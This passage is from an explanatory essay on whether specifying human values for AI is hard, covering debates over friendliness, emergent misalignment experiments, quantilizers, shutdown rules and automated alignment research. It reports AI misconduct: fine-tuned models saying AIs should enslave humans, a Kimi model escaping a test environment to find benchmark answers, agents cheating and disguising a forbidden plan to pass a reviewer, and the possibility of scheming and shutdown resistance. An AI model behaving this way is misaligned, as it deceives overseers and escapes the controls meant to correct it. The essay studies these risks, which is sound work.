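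Hibbard agreed that these problems were tricky, but expected a range of solutions to be adequate. He argued that reasonable people consider human extinction about the worst possible outcome, so an AI built on any of those solutions would avoid it. Muehlhauser replied that many people believe in fates worse than death, and that some would accept a painless extinction to end all suffering. He added that an AI could also prevent human extinction by keeping people in zoos.

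This exchange did not settle how narrow the target is, which is also uncertain in the debate over fragility. Hibbard was more worried about an AI that accurately learned the values of its rich and powerful owners and served nobody else. Conditional complexity does not protect against that, because a pointer to what the owner wants could be shorter than a pointer to what everyone wants.

### Knowing and caring

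AI researcher Richard Loosemore developed Hibbard's complaint about contradiction into a general objection. His paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) criticizes the story of an AI that is told to make people happy and puts everyone on a drug drip. Loosemore argued that such an AI would know that people were begging it to stop, that programmers make mistakes, and that its plan probably resulted from such a mistake. Yet in the story it carries out the plan as if its reasoning could not be wrong.

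Loosemore thought that an AI this careless about evidence would be careless about everything else, and so would never become clever enough to be dangerous. He preferred designs in which every conclusion has to fit a huge number of weak constraints, so that one bad definition could not override everything else the AI knew about happiness.

Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, had answered an earlier version of this objection in 2013. He argued that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant, but would act on that knowledge only if its goal referred to what they meant. A "Do What I Mean" instruction does not avoid the problem, because it has to go into the early AI that will later improve itself, which may not be able to understand it. The finished superintelligence could explain how to write the instruction, but by then it would be too late.

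Bensinger added that understanding language might be no easier than understanding values. An AI can't fully understand "be friendly" without knowing a lot about what people care about, so relying on language might even add to the work.

Loosemore and Bensinger were imagining different kinds of AI. Loosemore's argument works for an AI that interprets its goal with the same concepts it uses for everything else, because grossly misreading the goal would then be a sign of general incompetence. Bensinger's argument works for an AI whose goal is a separate formula, such as a paperclip count or the output of a smile detector, because learning more about people doesn't change the formula.

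Language models have weakened one of Bensinger's reasons, because they understand ordinary instructions, including "do what we mean", long before anyone has built a superintelligence. His distinction between understanding an instruction and being motivated to follow it still holds.

### Why behaviour is not enough

An AI might learn what people value by watching what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, proved that this can fail even if the AI knows everything a person would do in every situation and prefers simple explanations. They divided a person into a reward function, R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, p, which turns wants into actions and includes any biases. Together these produce the person's behaviour, π:

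p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. Suppose that Anna plays chess with her grandson every Sunday and always loses. At least three explanations fit all her moves:

| How Anna chooses her moves | What Anna wants |
|---|---|
| She picks the best move for getting what she wants | To lose |
| She picks the worst move for getting what she wants | To win |
| She makes these moves whatever she wants | Anything at all |

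Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reveal what Anna wants. The explanations in which she wants to win and in which she wants to lose are about equally simple, because they differ by little more than a minus sign in the planner and another in the reward. The explanation that leaves her wants open needs only a description of her moves. No explanation can be much shorter, since any planner and reward that produce those moves also describe them. The true account, in which Anna loves her grandson and is sometimes careless, may well be longer because it contains more than her moves.

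More observation would not help, since the proof already assumes complete knowledge of behaviour. The AI needs an assumption about how people's wants relate to their actions, such as that people who regret a choice have usually made a mistake. We make such assumptions about one another all the time. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* makes one when it treats Fred's choice of box A as an error rather than a sign that he dislikes diamonds.

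The result applies to a learner that starts with only a preference for simplicity. A language model learns from text in which people often attribute actions to love, weakness or error, so it can pick up the usual assumptions. Its builders still have to decide how far to trust those explanations, since people in the experiment with the switched photographs gave sincere reasons for choices they had never made.

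### What GPT-4 changed

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, had made one part of the problem look easier than MIRI had expected. GPT-4 usually gave reasonable answers about ethical problems, and it tended to do what users meant, not just what they literally said.

Barnett was interested in whether people could get at what an AI knows about human values. An AI might understand those values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. But GPT-4 would readily tell people which outcomes were good, nearly as well as an average person could. He thought a builder could soon ask a similar model to judge any outcome and use its answers as a value function. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AIs to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 cared about human values.

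According to Barnett, MIRI had thought it would be difficult both to produce such a function and to make an AI pursue it. He cited a 2016 paper in which MIRI's Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. In a talk the following year, Soares compared AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room. Barnett didn't expect near-future AIs to fail in that way.

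Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict which outcomes people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of wishes mattered because the builders would have to get something complicated into the AI's preferences, which was the unreliable step. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful but don't solve the main problem. He admitted that he had not expected GPT-4.

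One defender of MIRI pointed out that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers what is good" is also a very short specification. The reply was that a stranger would be slower than the AI and know little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share its knowledge.

Soares thought the hard part of choosing an AI's goals was finding ones that stay good when a superintelligence pursues them as hard as it can. In his view, GPT-4's answers to ethical questions, such as what to do when someone is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, did not address this. He thought careful people could find such goals indirectly, by describing how to work out what is worth pursuing. But if the AI relied on a language model's imitation of human reflection, small errors in the imitation could grow into large differences in the outcome. He also thought that choosing a goal was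 less than a fifth of the alignment problem, and that most of the rest was being able to direct an AI at any goal at all.

A commenter thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Everyday values are what people report when asked, and GPT-4 could describe them fairly well. Idealized values are the values people would reach after long reflection, as in extrapolated volition. Working those out might require new moral ideas, which could be as hard to find as new ideas in science.

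Barnett accepted the distinction but argued that many useful AIs don't need idealized values. An AI meant to cure cancer must know not to kill the patients, and everyday values are enough for that. Arbital had described even such limited tasks as very difficult to specify safely.

Barnett seems right to me about the informational part of the argument. People once expected that producing a rough, usable account of human values would take a lot of work, but builders now get one from ordinary language training. However, an account good enough for answering questions may not be good enough to maximize. A value function that is right about nearly every familiar case could still have a thin spike like the one Cross and colleagues constructed, and a strong enough optimizer would find it. A language model's judgement is therefore much more useful for checking plans that people can also examine than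 as the goal of an AI that nobody can stop.

### How trained models generalize

Experiments on language models give some idea of how easily a system meant to learn values can learn something else. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that see a user's choices learn the user's values or more superficial preferences. In the examples, the two always went together. A user might consistently prefer options that avoided harm and used formal language to options that promoted justice and used informal language. The test then reversed the pairing, and the model had to predict whether the user would choose an option that avoided harm in informal language or one that promoted justice in formal language.

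The nine models in the study followed the value 30 per cent of the time on average, and every one scored below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

The models tended to rely on formal language, much as the network in the tank problem relied on cloudy weather. The result shows that these models favour a superficial explanation when a deeper one also fits the examples. It doesn't show that they have learned little about values, since the examples never indicated which feature the user cared about. A developer who wants the deeper explanation has to provide examples that separate the two, or explain in words which one matters.

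Training can also affect far more than the developer intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a model writing insecure code without telling the user. None of the examples were about ethics or AI. Yet when the researchers asked the trained model a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, they classed about 20 per cent of its answers as misaligned. It said, for example, that AIs should enslave humans, and it gave harmful advice. The original model gave no such answers to those questions.

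Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly sabotage a user's program, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). Researchers at OpenAI found features inside a model that controlled the effect, including one associated with morally dubious characters. They also found that training on a few hundred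 examples of good behaviour undid it.

These results support both sides. A small amount of training on one narrow fault can spoil a model's conduct across many subjects, which is bad news for anyone hoping to aim an AI without great care. But it also suggests the model represents many kinds of good and bad conduct together, so a little training can shift them all at once. If its values were unrelated to one another, training on insecure code would not have changed its opinions about enslaving people. Yudkowsky, who had not predicted the result, thought this was very good news.

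Anthropic relies on such connections in the written specification for its Claude models, a constitution published in January 2026. The document is more than 20,000 words long and consists mostly of explanations in ordinary prose, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. Anthropic wrote that by words like "good" and "ethical" it generally means whatever they normally mean. It doesn't give technical definitions, and it leaves much of the words' application to Claude's judgement.

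At six characters a word, Claude's constitution takes up about 120 kilobytes, less than a six-thousandth of the human genome's 775 megabytes. It would be useless to a program that knew nothing about people. It can guide Claude because Claude has already learned what honesty, cruelty and care are from an enormous amount of human writing. The constitution can be this short only because of what Claude already knows.

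Besides writing the constitution, Anthropic has to train Claude to act on it and check whether the training succeeded. The company acknowledges that its methods are imperfect and that Claude may have mistaken values without knowing it. In the constitution, Anthropic therefore asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. In 2001, Yudkowsky similarly wanted his AI to accept correction because its description of the right goal might be wrong.

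## Whether friendliness only ever adds to the cost of general intelligence

A company that doesn't care about safety may still have to teach its AI a lot about what people want, because otherwise nobody will buy it. This possibility is missing from the original argument, in which friendliness is purely extra work that does nothing for capability.

Something weaker is true by definition. Take every AI design that reaches a given level of capability. The Friendly designs are a subset of these, and the cheapest member of a subset can't be cheaper than the cheapest member of the whole set. If C is the set of capable designs and F is the set of Friendly ones among them:

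lowest cost in F ≥ lowest cost in C

For the same reason, the cheapest red car can't cost less than the cheapest car. But the difference might be the price of a tin of paint, or nothing if the cheapest car is already red. The extra cost of friendliness could likewise be anything from zero upwards.

Like Friendly designs, unfriendly designs are a subset of capable designs, so the cheapest unfriendly design must also cost at least as much as the cheapest capable one. Every capable design is either Friendly or not, so the cheapest belongs to one of these two groups, and that group has no extra cost. We need an argument about real designs to determine which group it is, such as the one from the complexity and fragility of human values.

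This assumes a clear line between the two groups, which not everyone accepted. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed the Institute with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who shared its fears. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) also records the opinion of Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to what actually happened.

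The inequality also concerns the easiest possible designs, but people can build only the designs they have thought of. According to *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, people at the Institute expected friendliness research to give them a decisive advantage in building AI. They reasoned that safety can't be added afterwards, so the research has to settle basic design questions, and the answers would save any AI builder a lot of effort. A careful project could then beat a careless one, even if there were an easier unsafe design that nobody had found. The paper is sceptical, comparing the hoped-for theory with AIXI and predicting that any working version would need the same compromises and rules of thumb as everyone else's AI.

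### Shared work and extra work

Suppose a capable AI takes 1,000 person-years to build, and making it friendly involves 200 person-years of work. The table compares a case in which a tenth of the friendliness work also helps capability with one in which nine-tenths does. A careless project also does this shared work, because it helps capability.

| Person-years | Small overlap | Large overlap |
|---|---|---|
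| Helps only capability | 980 | 820 |
| Helps both | 20 | 180 |
| Helps only friendliness | 180 | 20 |
| Careless project's total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Careful project's total | 1,180 | 1,020 |
| Extra cost of friendliness | 18% | 2% |

Friendliness takes just as much work in both cases. With a large overlap, though, the careless project can't avoid most of it.

The table assumes that the careful project builds the rest of its AI in the same way. If it instead has to replace shortcuts that take 300 person-years with cleaner methods that take 600, it needs another 300 person-years, and the extra effort rises to 32 per cent even with a large overlap. Yudkowsky's reply to the critique suggests a far higher figure for adding friendliness to an AI that somebody else designed without it. He suspected that people who seriously attempted this would soon find it harder than building the surrounding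 AI themselves, which would put the extra effort above 100 per cent by the table's measure.

The size of the overlap also depends on what "capable" means. If it means able to achieve whatever goal the AI has, a paperclip maximizer qualifies without any concern for people. If it means able to do what customers ask, an AI that misunderstands them is less capable, and teaching it what they want counts as work on capability. The Institute meant the first, while companies mostly care about the second.

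Karnofsky thought that if the Institute had unusual insights into AI, it should be able to turn some of them into harmless products, such as better speech recognition or translation. Tallinn answered that nobody would require the cure for a fatal disease to have a use in another field. That is a fair defence of the research, but Tallinn was conceding that it might overlap little with other AI work. The lack of products was only weak evidence of a small overlap, since the Institute had few researchers and wasn't trying to sell anything.

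The work of protecting an AI's goal while it rewrites itself partly overlaps with the work of making it capable. In the same reply, Yudkowsky objected to any design in which each rewrite has its own independent chance of warping the goal. If that chance were 1 in 100 million, the goal would survive a billion rewrites only about once in 22,000 tries. To make its survival 99 per cent likely, the developers would have to reduce the chance to about 1 in 100 billion per rewrite. The same arithmetic applies to the AI's abilities, which a bad rewrite could also damage, so even a careless project has a reason to develop some of the same methods. But an AI that has become a worse planner will probably do badly on tests, and the developers can then go back to an earlier version, whereas an AI with a warped goal may pass every test.

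### What customers will pay for

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) expected researchers to learn about intelligence and ethics together. He wanted them to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, and robot maids and butlers, and study both how these systems thought and how they behaved towards people. He argued that people know their own values largely through practice and empathy, so an AI would probably learn them best by interacting with people. He also doubted that human values were especially fragile, since they had already changed a great deal and taken many forms.

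Goertzel's essay doesn't claim that friendliness requires no extra resources. He had sketched a design that he considered closer to provably Friendly than anything the Institute had published, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. He suspected that any practical general intelligence would be somewhat unpredictable. On this view, proving that an AI is safe may take more resources than anyone has, while ordinary good behaviour requires fairly little beyond the work developers would do anyway.

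The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the commercial point more directly, including in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He imagines a household robot that has to feed hungry children, finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat, because it doesn't understand that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. One such story in the newspapers could destroy the market for household robots, so their makers have a strong reason to work on values even if they don't worry about superintelligence.

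Sales on a large scale can expose mistakes so rare that few laboratory tests would find them. If a million robots each do ten tasks a day, they do 3.65 billion tasks a year, and a fault that occurs once in a billion tasks will turn up three or four times. But the robots encounter only household situations and have only the powers of household robots. A robot that leaves the cat alone because cooking it would bring complaints behaves just like one that cares about the family, until it can prevent the complaints. Good products therefore don't prove that an AI's goal would be safe under much stronger optimization.

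The market can also reward the wrong behavior, since customers may prefer an assistant that flatters them and some will pay for one that helps them harm other people. But customers usually have good reason to avoid a model that cheats. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, mentions that an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot, Kimi K3, escaped from a test environment in August 2026 to find a benchmark's answers online. A model that cheats on tests might also fake its results at work, so a developer who cares only about sales would want to correct it.

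### What alignment training costs and gains

OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022, is a classic example of safety-related work that made a model more useful. GPT-3, the model they started from, had learned to continue text, so it might respond to a question by adding more questions. About forty contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts. The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings, then used its predictions as a reward to train GPT-3 further.

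The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for the largest version took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. This figure leaves out the contractors' work and the experiments that led to the method. The extra training made the model worse at some standard tests of reading and translation, a loss that the researchers called an "alignment tax". They removed most of this loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training.

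Any company that sells a chatbot would do this work, so most of it belongs in the shared part of the table. But the method rewards what raters approve of, which may differ from what is good for them.

Newer measurements also show both gains and losses. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, made-up claims and unnecessary power-seeking. A training method was rejected if it clearly worsened a model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow exact instructions.

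The best methods reduced all ten faults. General knowledge scores stayed level or rose in eight of the ten cases, and mathematics scores did so in seven, though mathematics fell by 10 points when the fault was exploiting loopholes in a task. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, including deception and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with harmful requests).

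Each of these falls could be due to chance, because with only 200 test prompts the check could not reliably detect a loss smaller than about 11 to 13 points. But if the training had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in 1,024 tries. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, since some of the tests share a starting model and all of them use the same prompts, but a real loss still seems likely.

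The capability loss may come partly from how the agents searched. They earned a higher score for reducing the fault, but nothing for keeping a capability above the level needed to pass. Given Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes, we would expect such a search to lose as much capability as the check allowed. A search that also rewarded instruction-following might have found methods with a smaller loss. The models were also small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may lose less.

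Customers would pay to correct several of the ten faults. A business doesn't want an assistant that invents facts, hides its uncertainty or obeys instructions a stranger has planted in a document. It has less reason to pay for a model that refuses harmful requests, because refusals mostly benefit other people. The overlap with commercial work therefore varies a lot, even among faults that one laboratory treats in much the same way.

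### Doing without a full account of value

Friendliness might also require less extra work if a useful AI didn't need a complete account of human values. In his emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky described an AI that works like Google Maps. The user gives it a goal, it prints a set of instructions, and the user can change the goal or add conditions before acting on them. He reduced the idea to two lines of code, one that predicts the results of a possible action and one that prints the prediction. Such an AI would have no goal of its own in the world. He accepted Yudkowsky's point about the hidden complexity of wishes, but thought it applied to machines that bring about outcomes rather than machines that report on them.

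In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Institute that made this distinction between tools and agents central. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces the part about a powerful agent with a carefully designed Friendly goal. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one would allow no experiments first. On these figures, the careful project would do all the extra work friendliness requires for less than a 10 per cent chance of avoiding disaster.

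People using a tool supply the missing values themselves when they read its plan. Someone who asks how to get their mother out of a burning building will reject a plan that involves an explosion, even if they didn't rule out explosions in advance. This works only if they can understand the plan and have time to read it.

Tallinn's main reply was that a tool is unstable because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program that keeps asking for the best next action and carries it out. He imagined one that asks which messages to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky thought that connecting Google Maps to a car in this way was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. He was wrong about the temptation with AI. Companies now sell their best models as agents that act for the user, because people want the work done, not just instructions for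 doing it.

Giving the AI a narrow task also reduces the information it needs about human values. An AI that designs a more efficient aircraft probably doesn't need information about people's dislike of boredom, but it does need information about which side effects matter, such as noise and pollution. A stronger optimizer will consider more ways of doing the task, so there will be more side effects to rule out. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes the company's aim as very advanced systems that focus on particular problems, within limits and without a high degree of autonomy.

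Quantilizers limit the optimization instead of the task. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed them in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a trusted source of actions, such as things a human worker might do. It ranks these by an ordinary proxy goal, then picks one at random from the best fraction, *q*. This can make any given action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, so the following holds for every kind of harm, including kinds that nobody has thought of:

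expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted source

Suppose a human worker would choose a catastrophic action once in a million times. A quantilizer that picks at random from the best 1 per cent of the worker's possible actions, as ranked by a proxy, would do so at most once in 10,000 times. Its actions would rank, on average, around the top 0.5 per cent, similar to the best of a couple of hundred attempts by the worker. The quantilizer needs no description of human values, because the worker already avoids most disasters.

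The quantilizer's safety limits its capability. If a human worker would think of a brilliant plan only once in a billion tries, the quantilizer will choose it at most once in 10 million. Setting *q* lower gives better plans but weakens the guarantee. The risks also add up, since a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe on each of 10,000 independent tasks gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. Like Marklund and colleagues' result about weaker AIs, quantilization is a way to get something useful from an imperfect goal, but it doesn't give the power of a superintelligence.

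Developers could also concentrate on making an AI accept correction. A rule about shutdown takes far fewer words than an account of everything people care about. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported that the draft is 37 pages long and that Microsoft intends it to guide its models from 2027.

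A short rule may still be hard to turn into a goal. An AI that rates being shut down below continuing its work has a reason to resist, like Omohundro's chess robot, and one that rates shutdown higher has a reason to provoke it. In the comments on the critique of the Institute's plan, Yudkowsky described a hard open problem: writing a utility function that would make an AI want to be suspended and examined in the right circumstances, and keep wanting this after it rewrote itself. That problem would remain even if human values were simple.

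These systems are attempts to manage without the kind of Friendly AI the Institute wanted, one that people could leave to act alone with enormous power. Their developers therefore give up some capability, such as when the model abandons a task or a plan has to wait for someone to read it. A competitor can win customers by dropping these limits, so the limits help most where the law or buyers' fear of accidents makes competitors keep them too.

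### Safety costs that would remain if values were simple

Some safety measures add to the cost of a model without requiring any account of human values. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it planned to let anyone download the model. Because nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded, the company removed material about cyberattacks before training. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, says that Moonshot also removed such material from its reinforcement learning environments and meant to preserve general programming skill.

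On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, while the released model, K3.1 Pro, solved 81 per cent and so failed twice as often. K3.1 Pro still did far better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3 per cent. According to Constantin, Moonshot measured 85.7 per cent for DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, so the cuts put K3.1 Pro behind a competitor it would otherwise have beaten.

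This was a deliberate loss of capability for the sake of safety, and competitors can decline to make the same sacrifice. But it has nothing to do with the complexity of value. Moonshot would have faced the same decision even if everything people care about fitted into one line of code, because the danger comes from what users might do with the model. Treating AI companies' total safety spending as a measure of how hard human values are to specify would therefore count many unrelated costs, including security against theft, tests for dangerous knowledge, and much of the work of keeping any goal stable.

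### Whether automation shrinks the extra cost

Chen and colleagues' experiment also shows how cheap some alignment work has become. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results for up to 48 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so the agents cost at most about $960 per fault, not counting the computers that trained the models. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour to suggest methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

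For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents, as the paper acknowledges. The 28 researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts.

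In a separate trial with a model from a real product, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65 per cent in a simulated audit of all ten faults. The finished Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, so reaching 65 per cent took more training than the 2,400 examples alone.

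Other projects have automated parts of the work. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, described an agent that reduces faults such as sycophancy and political bias with very little human help. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it, which is closer to what the Institute worried about. The agents did better than human researchers on that problem too.

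These results make it much cheaper to correct a fault that somebody can measure. People still had to choose the ten faults, and the researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers by hand before accepting each test. Chen and colleagues also warned that the agents have nothing to improve if a fault is too new or too rare to have a test. Some faults might appear only after an AI has worked for days, which would make each attempt to fix them slow and expensive.

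Automation can also reduce the work on friendliness while making it a larger share of the total. As an invented example, suppose people can easily measure success in 950 of the 1,000 person-years of capability work, but in only 160 of 200 person-years of separate work on friendliness. If AI reduces the measurable work to a fiftieth and the rest stays the same, capability work falls to 69 person-years and friendliness work to about 43. Friendliness then takes less than a quarter of the work it did before, but it now equals 63 per cent of the capability work, up from 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues had a similar worry, that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

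A monitor and a second review also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in some it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating, though they noted that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. *Can we safely automate alignment research* treats scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from the people in charge, as a separate obstacle from the ordinary difficulty of judging research. A scheming AI could deliberately produce safety work that looks sound but isn't, so a project would need either trustworthy AIs or a reliable way to check their work before it could count on these savings.
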